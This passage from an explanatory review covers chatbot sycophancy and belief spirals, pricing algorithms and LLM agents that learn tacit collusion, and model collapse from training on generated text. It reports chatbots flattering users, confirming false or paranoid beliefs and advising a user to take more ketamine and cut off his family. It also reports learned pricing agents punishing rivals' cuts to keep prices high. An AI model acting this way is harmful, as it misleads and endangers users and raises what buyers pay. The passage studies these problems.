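*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that users do not want ever more flattery. About 1,500 Americans made a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, and before others to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable,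 and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

These results are compatible with the others because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. People may prefer that amount of agreement to none, but not want more. If so, training on ratings would push a chatbot's sycophancy towards the level users prefer but not beyond it. That level could still be higher than is good for them.

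In the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, though, sycophantic advice did not seem to make people more extreme. They compared the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions, and found that talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations. People also did better on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. Extra sycophancy weakened the benefit but did not reverse it. Even slanted advice contains information, and users seemed to allow for the slant. However, the conversations lasted at most four minutes, and dividing money between savings and shares is unlike deciding whether to forgive a sister.

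### What ratings record in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has data on both users' ratings and the conversations they rated. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors worked at Anthropic, used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Some answers, for example, told users that their fears of persecution were "CONFIRMED". Among severe cases, the potential for distorted beliefs was the most common problem, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

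The researchers then applied the classifier to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers also used the classifier to find signs that harm had already happened. When people seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were above average. When they had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that did not reflect their own values, ratings were well below average, because many of these conversations included expressions of regret. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later felt that the words weren't their own.

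Users can therefore mark down an answer if they notice its harm before rating it. Ratings offer little protection against false beliefs, because users who don't realise an answer has misled them have no reason to mark it down.

This is a correlation in data from people who chose to give feedback. The researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and the classifier makes mistakes. The share of flagged interactions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not identify the cause. One possible cause is a change in who gives feedback. As models make fewer basic errors, people have less to complain about, so emotional conversations may make up more of the ratings. Such a change would also affect any model trained on those ratings.

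Favourable ratings do not always produce a harmful reward. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out problematic answers, generated up to 32 answers to each and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed the rate of problematic ones, so selecting by the model's score neither promoted the kind of answer that users apparently liked nor filtered it out.

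### Belief spirals

A second loop can operate within a single conversation, without any retraining. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. After weeks of conversation with a chatbot, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on its advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people with outlandish beliefs.

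Chandra and colleagues modelled a perfectly logical user to test whether sycophancy alone could produce such a spiral. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced and can invent evidence to do so.

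The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds for the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds and receives twelve more reports for one claim than for the other, her odds rise to about 130 to 1, or more than 99 per cent confidence. Each supportive report also makes her more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round, which completes the feedback loop.

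When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. Even when only a tenth of its answers were sycophantic, such spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, so tailoring answers to the user's opinion did harm beyond that of the false evidence.

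Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40 per cent of the time. An honest but always sycophantic chatbot does so unless both pieces of evidence support the truth, which happens 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). It therefore supports the false claim in the other 64 per cent of rounds without saying anything untrue. If the chatbot is sycophantic in more than about 42 per cent of its answers, it supports the false claim more than half the time, and a user who is already convinced of that claim will tend to become more certain. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of their answers.

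Warning the user also helps only partly. In another version of the model, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its answers. Spirals become much rarer, and they decline again when the chatbot flatters so often that she notices. But a chatbot that selects true facts is harder to detect than one that invents false ones, and it was more dangerous for a warned user. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral.

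The simulated user has no friends, books or other sources of evidence, and she stays for 100 rounds. Most people have other sources and leave sooner, which may be why the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's short conversations moved away from their first leanings. The model shows that intelligence and logic are not enough to protect someone who relies on a single agreeable source, but it can't be used to estimate how many people are in that position. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes the problem with different mathematics, in which a user's opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

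The two loops could reinforce each other. If people in a spiral rate supportive answers highly, as the Claude data suggest, training on those ratings would make the next version more supportive of beliefs like theirs. None of these studies followed that process through successive versions of a real chatbot.

### How current models score

Sycophancy scores depend heavily on what a test counts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, measured how often a model explicitly approves of what a user did, as a share of the answers that clearly approve or disapprove. Eleven models tested between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, approved 49 per cent more often than humans did. One part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only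 posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, so the human approval rate is zero by design. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time, which is still a high rate for cases with such a clear verdict.

Conlon and Schwardmann instead counted the arguments for and against a user's leaning. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones. Scores should have risen if training on ratings steadily increased sycophancy across the industry, but companies also train against sycophancy, which could have offset the effect of ratings.

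Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their lives. The rate was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. It was 18 per cent when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9 per cent when they did not. These figures are not comparable with the 51 per cent for the Reddit posts, because most people who ask for guidance have done nothing wrong.

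Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back, had the model produce two answers to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade them against the company's written principles. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to this training alone, because many other things changed between the two models.

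In this method, the company used users' feedback to find failures, but the reward came from a separate grader instead of the users. This removes the direct incentive to please the user. A grader can still miss subtle harm, as the filter in the booking experiment did when the model began talking people out of their trips.

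## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software pursues profit, a simpler objective than a chatbot's, and can achieve it at buyers' expense. Its environment consists largely of other sellers' software, which may be learning at the same time. One program's price affects its rival's sales, the rival adjusts, and the first program's next data include that adjustment.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

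Suppose two sellers offer similar products that each cost 10 to supply. If seller 1 charges p₁ and seller 2 charges p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 40 − 2p₁ + p₂

units, and the same formula with the prices swapped gives seller 2's sales. The numbers are invented, but the formula has the same form as one used by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
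|---|---|---|
| Both charge 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Both charge 25 | 225 | 225 |
| Seller 1 charges 21, seller 2 charges 25 | 253 | 165 |

The competitive price is 20, because neither seller can earn more by changing its price while the other stays at 20. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both businesses would choose, is 25. At that price, buyers pay 5 more per unit and buy 30 units instead of 40.

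When both sellers charge 25, one can gain 28 by cutting its price to 21 for one period. But if both then charge 20, it loses 25 per period, so the cut loses money overall if the retaliation lasts two periods. Sellers who expect retaliation can therefore keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Economists call this tacit collusion.

### Two Q-learning agents

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find this strategy by trial and error. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action was one of 15 possible prices, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After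 every period, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much later profits count. In the invented market above, suppose a seller's entry for charging 25 after both sellers charged 20 is 4,200. The seller charges 25, the rival also moves to 25, and the seller earns 225. If the best entry for the new situation is 4,500 and α is 0.15, the old entry rises to 4,245.

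At first the agents chose prices at random, but they did so less often over time. They had no information about demand, no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, normally stopping each run once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

They measured excess profit with the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

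where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit at competitive prices and πᴹ the profit at monopoly prices. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. Prices rose by less than this may suggest, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. In the invented market, two sellers who charge 23 earn 221 each, a profit gain of 84 per cent, although 23 is only 60 per cent of the way from 20 to 25.

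In the settings that the researchers studied most closely, the profit gain was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

### The response to a price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. A company would probably soon replace a program with that flaw. To distinguish collusion from this failure, Calvano and colleagues waited until both agents had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue as they had learned.

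The other agent retaliated. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, with a cost of 1, it lowered its price by about 13 per cent in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the cheating agent's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and more than 95 per cent of cuts were unprofitable. After a small cut, both agents went even lower in the next period, which makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as a simple return to a stable price.

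This pattern meets a stricter definition of collusion used by many economists, in which sellers keep prices high by rewarding each other's high prices and punishing low ones. Two controls support this interpretation. Agents with no memory of past prices could not punish a price cut, and they priced close to the competitive level. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, which made future punishment matter less, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Up to about 12 percentage points of that gain could come from the limited set of prices available to the agents.

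### Training time and settings

At the midpoint of the tested settings, the agents took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues argue that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that companies could train their programs in simulation. But when they paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. With further training, most of the gain returned in less than a tenth of the original training time.

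The result also depends on the algorithm. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude, and finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. Calvano and colleagues varied the speed of exploration, but exploration eventually faded out in all of those runs. Agents based on deep learning, a more flexible method, also learned to keep prices high in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023).

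A broader comparison gave mostly competitive results. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. Of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, 20 had reached the competitive price range after ten million periods. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed near the highest allowed.

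### High prices without punishment

Poor exploration can keep prices high even if neither seller retaliates. In the invented market, suppose a seller earns 198 by charging 21 while its rival charges 20. Later both charge 25 and each earn 225. A program that learns only from prices it has charged still records a profit of 198 for a price of 21, so it may never return to 21, which would now earn 253. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can reach high prices this way and keep them forever, without threats. It also cites simulations in which programs that estimated the profit from prices they had not charged behaved competitively.

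A seller can also make the mistake with an ordinary forecast of demand. Suppose the two sellers' prices have usually moved together. Each sells 40 − p units at a shared price of p, so a seller who ignores its rival concludes that raising its price by 1 loses one sale. It would lose two if the rival's price stayed the same. Under the mistaken forecast, the best price is 25, which is also the monopoly price. If both sellers charge it, each sells the 15 units its model predicted, so retraining leaves the wrong model and the high price unchanged. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that pricing methods of this general kind can systematically raise prices, even if the sellers' programs are not exactly synchronised.

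Such prices aren't collusion in the strict sense, but buyers pay just as much. The difference matters mainly for the remedy. Exploring more would lead a seller to cut prices if they were high only because it hadn't discovered that a cut was profitable, but not if its rival would retaliate.

High prices that arise without threats are not always mistakes. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a result in which one seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. If the other seller maximises its own revenue against that algorithm, prices end up near the monopoly level.

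### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where learning-based pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not announce that they use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. According to a summary by two of the researchers, about 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017 (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

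Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters often help to pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, by about 15 per cent. A hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre would rise by 1.2 cents.

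Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some stations adopted pricing algorithms. Where all of them did, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. Stations in the markets with full adoption also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

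This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, if brands did not make other changes at the same time. It is weaker evidence that programs learned to collude, because immediate matching could be a learned punishment or a rule someone wrote. The study had no data on which program each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems, so competing stations may have had the same supplier.

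### Language models as pricing agents

A language model can set prices without long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, the model received its seller's costs, up to 100 periods of past sales and prices, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that the rival was also a computer.

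Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times. One included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a statement that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The first prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and total profits close to the maximum. A company could therefore raise prices through innocent wording in a prompt. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

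The models often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, so the concern contributed to high prices but is unlikely to be the only cause.

Keppo and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains when sellers differ. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and told "patient" agents to value long-run profit and "short-sighted" ones to value immediate profit.

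| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Two short-sighted models priced competitively. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. Sellers may also rely on the same model, a case that Cao and Hu (2026) analyse mathematically in *LLM Collusion*.

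Bichler and colleagues found in October 2026 that prices also depend on how a company connects the model to the market. Models that set a price every period from a full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves even when the products were identical. Other models received a summary of past results every 25 periods and returned a set of probabilities, from which software drew the prices. These models moved towards competitive prices against copies of themselves. When models connected in different ways competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Regulators would have to examine the whole system, because the prompt alone would not reveal these differences.

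### Why fixed rivals hide the effect

A company might test its pricing program against rivals with fixed prices. In the invented market, the program does best by matching a rival fixed at 20 and by undercutting a rival fixed at 25 with a price of 21.25. The program appears to compete in both tests, but it cannot learn from them that keeping its price high can lead a rival to do the same.

Keppo and colleagues found that when a patient language model faced a Q-learning agent that had stopped learning, prices were 2 per cent above the competitive level. When the agent continued to learn, prices were 8 per cent above it, though the pair never achieved stable collusion. The German study found a similar pattern, with no rise in margins in small markets when only some stations adopted the software. Testing a program only against a copy of itself can overstate how far prices will rise, because real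 rivals may use different software that is harder to coordinate with.

### The law on prices raised without an agreement

Competition law usually prohibits agreements to raise prices, not high prices themselves. *Learning to Charge More* notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and that the American cases on algorithmic pricing so far have rested on alleged agreements. Clark and Ershov similarly conclude that in most countries a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law.

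The best-known cases concern RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, claiming that landlords used the software to coordinate higher rents. RealPage settled the federal case, which was about competitors sharing information, through a consent decree. American courts are still deciding whether such arrangements are automatically illegal or should be judged case by case on their effects, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States State Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

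In October 2025, New York and California became the first American states to restrict pricing algorithms through their antitrust laws. New York's law covers software for setting rents. RealPage sued in November to block it, arguing that it violates free speech by restricting lawful advice. The court had not yet ruled on the request when Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) appeared in December. Several cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia, have banned rent-setting software.

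California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry and prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted New York and California* explains that the term means technology used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also makes it easier to bring some civil claims and bans coercing another business into using such technology. Because the main prohibition requires an agreement, it would not apply to two sellers whose separate programs had learned to keep prices high, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

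One proposal is to regulate the pricing strategy instead of looking for an agreement between companies. Investigators can rerun a company's program, unlike a manager's decisions. They can put it in a simulated market, cut a competitor's price and see whether the program retaliates. *Learning to Charge More* warns that a test for punishment would miss prices that stay high because a program explores alternatives poorly. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested other changes to consider if evidence of harm grew. Companies already found to have restricted competition might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute, and the law might also cover software suppliers.

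## Language models trained on their own output

Language models, like pricing programs, can learn from data that other programs have shaped. People publish text that a model wrote or edited, web crawlers copy it along with the rest of the web, and developers train later models on the copies. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

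The objective at this stage of training is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. A model can do this well on generated text while getting worse at predicting what people write. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

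### Why rare items disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die, which can stand for a language of six equally common words. The die is rolled ten times, then reweighted so that each number's probability matches its share of the rolls, and the process is repeated with the reweighted die. There is a 73 per cent chance that at least one number will be missing from the first ten rolls. A missing number is given a probability of zero, so it can never appear in a later round.

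The table shows one run with invented rolls. Its measure of variety is the chance that two rolls of the reweighted die would differ, which is 0.83 for a fair die.

| Round | Times each number came up (1 to 6) | Variety in this run | Average variety over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4, 0, 1, 0, 3, 2 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 4, 0, 2, 0, 2, 2 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
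| 4 | 6, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that when each model is trained only on n samples from the previous one, the average variety of the output is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. If the model is of a fair six-sided die, re-estimated from ten rolls each round, the chance that two rolls differ falls by a tenth per round on average, from 0.83 to 0.29 after ten rounds.

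A language with only two words shows where the loss comes from. If the first word has probability p, the variance of a single draw (scored 1 for that word and 0 for the other) is p(1 − p). The next estimate, p′, equals p on average, but it varies by chance, so the average of p′² is p² + p(1 − p)/n. The expected variance in the next round is therefore

p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)

Each estimate is unbiased and matches its own data exactly. Eventually every roll shows the same number. The model then stops changing and predicts its data perfectly, but it assigns zero probability to the other five numbers. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that geneticists know the same process as drift, in which a gene variant can vanish from a small population by chance.

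Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that when each model is trained on the previous one's output, the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. By their formula, a word that occurs once in a large collection has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing after one round and an 84 per cent chance after ten. For a word that occurs 100 times, the chance after ten rounds is less than one in ten million. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that at this rate people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

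But a language model also has to learn which words follow which, and Seddik and colleagues note that the training data can contain few examples of a given context. The word "river" may occur millions of times, for example, while only three sentences name the river that runs through a particular village.

### The first prominent experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it generate the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations.

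Performance was measured by perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, the increase was minor.

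In the samples, the first model was given a passage about medieval church towers and wrote about church architecture, with some muddled dates. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more text to which the original model would have assigned a very high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. Unlike the die, which can only lose numbers, a real model can also add errors, because it may be unable to represent its data fully or training may not find the best fit.

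The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the narrowing because it looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities. Repetition was not the whole explanation, though, because a penalty on repeated phrases made later models perform even worse.

### Keeping the original data

In most of these experiments, each generation's text replaced the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, in which the original data stay in the training set and each model's output is added. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. The table gives the loss on held-out stories in nats. This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

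| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulated | Round 4, replaced | Round 10, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, favouring likelier words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacing the first model's training data with generated text for ten rounds raised its perplexity from about 6 to 18. Adding generated text to the existing data instead slightly lowered the loss in every case, partly because the training set grew. To check whether size alone explained the difference, the researchers also replaced the data with increasingly large sets of only generated text. The first model's loss still rose, reaching 2.18 by round 4.

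Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship and then generates new data with fresh random noise. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n rounds is

replaced: c × n

accumulated: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the squared error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. With accumulation, data from round i make up 1/i of the training set when they arrive, so their noise adds c/i² to the squared error.

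The same series applies to the die. If every reweighting uses all the rolls so far, average variety is still 0.71 after ten rounds and never falls below 0.70. A number that came up in the first ten rolls can't vanish, although its share may settle at the wrong value, as patrol shares did in the policing urn with equal crime rates. A number missing from the first ten rolls still can't come up later.

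Rare features can disappear even when average error is bounded. When the researchers trained image models on photographs of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise expect future models to lose some rare human material, though they don't know how much or how quickly.

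Some of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit and the loss of rare data. A model whose error rises and then levels off has collapsed under the first of these definitions but not the second.

### How developers train models in 2026

Accumulation is the better description of current practice. Common Crawl, a foundation that has regularly copied the public web since 2008, keeps its old snapshots, and developers train the most widely used language models on filtered versions of them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies have already collected large amounts of text that people wrote before generated text became common. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Visokay and colleagues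 estimate that about three-quarters of web pages in August 2026 still contained no AI-generated or AI-edited text. People also keep writing new pages, and the accumulation experiments did not include this new human text.

Real training also departs from the theory in less reassuring ways. The bound assumes that each round adds the same amount of generated text, but the share of pages containing such text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Developers may also train on only a sample of the accumulated text. In experiments with such samples, the error seemed to stabilise, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it always does.

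Developers also generate some training text on purpose. Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 models, found that models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on generated textbooks gave notably worse results in many subjects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping human data in the mix as the standard protection against collapse.

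Unlabelled text from the web is harder to manage. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) write in *Language Generation with Replay* that developers respond with data cleaning, watermarks, policies on synthetic data or, in some cases, "blissful ignorance". *SynthSentry* (2026) objects that the known ways of changing the training loop assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text or has labels for it.

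### A frozen copy as the writer

When a model trains on its own output, the text is machine-made, and the model's learning alters the text it will learn from next. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, October 2026) separates these two changes. It concerns models that keep updating some of their parameters while they run, so the whole loop takes place within one long stream of text.

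Each model began with about 8,000 tokens from a book. It then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens and updated itself on each chunk. At intervals, the researchers tested how well it predicted later human-written passages from the same book. In the control, the model also wrote and read its own text but discarded the updates. Excess harm is the rise in loss on those passages beyond any rise in the control.

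In the key comparison, a frozen copy of the starting model wrote all the chunks, while a second copy trained on them and took the tests. The second copy still learned from machine-generated text, but its updates could not affect later chunks. Weng and colleagues' out-of-loop control for restaurant recommenders instead broke the loop by stopping the learning.

| Model | Excess harm, own text (nats) | Excess harm, frozen copy's text (nats) | Harm removed |
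|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3.01 | 0.052 | 98.3% |
| 760 million parameters | 6.00 | 0.073 | 98.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.40 | – | – |

An increase of 3.01 nats multiplies perplexity by about 20, while 0.052 nats raises it by about 5 per cent. The size of the updates doesn't explain the difference, because in the 125-million-parameter model the learner's parameters moved further from their starting values with the frozen writer than without it.

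The frozen copy never deteriorated, so its text stayed varied, whereas the model in the closed loop came to repeat itself almost constantly. The result therefore does not show that machine-made text is harmless. To test deteriorated text, Luo and colleagues gave a different model saved text from a deteriorated stream. Reading this text without learning from it raised the model's loss on human passages by 1.61 nats above the control, and learning from it as well raised the loss by 3.87. The feedback mattered because it made the text bad, and the bad text harmed even a model that had not produced it.

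Human text interrupted the process. Replacing 11 of the 105 chunks with evenly spaced human text cut the harm to about 37 per cent of its original level, and replacing 21 cut it to 7 per cent. With 33 human chunks, about 6 per cent of the harm remained if they were evenly spaced, but about 60 per cent if they came in bursts.

These percentages can't be applied to commercial training, because the models were small and the web mixes the output of many models with human writing. The harm also depends on the learning rate. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model that the researchers updated in the same way, lost 1.23 nats at one learning rate but showed no clear harm at a rate ten times lower.

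### Evidence from the web

Visokay and colleagues based their estimate on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They corrected for AI detectors' errors, partly by running the detectors on pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text. AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 32.8 per cent of English-only pages and 17.0 per cent of pages with no English. The figure was 29.5 per cent for .com addresses and about 6 per cent for .edu and .gov.

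The share of pages containing such text was also higher on sites with few links from important sites. It was 27.5 per cent in the least connected group and 11.6 per cent in the most connected. A developer could avoid much of this text by favouring well-connected sites. But the least connected group consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, which may be the only sources for many rare facts, so a filter meant to prevent the loss of such facts could cause it.

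Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at newly published English-language sites and found that a higher share, about 35 per cent, were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Two such sites were on average 33 per cent more similar in meaning than two other sites, though similarity was low in both cases (0.070 against 0.053, where 1 means the same meaning). In months with more AI text, the sites as a whole were also more alike in meaning. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either uniformity of style or factual errors.

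These are correlations, and AI text may be more common on subjects where sites already resemble each other. Even if AI made the sites more alike, that would show only the first half of the loop, in which models change the web. There is laboratory evidence for the second half, in which the changed web makes later models worse, but no comparable measurement in commercial models. Dolezal and colleagues add that it is still unclear whether the damage occurs only when a model trains on text from its own predecessors or also when the text comes from many different models.

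Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because AI companies have mostly not disclosed how far they filter generated text out of their training data, as *Dream machine* (2026) notes. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on a recent crawl and one on the same amount of text with the generated pages removed, and compare how well they predict rare human writing. Average scores would not be enough, since a model can get better at predicting common material while getting worse at rare material. The comparison would still be imperfect, because tools for detecting generated text would miss some generated pages and wrongly remove some human ones.

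## What the cases share and where they differ

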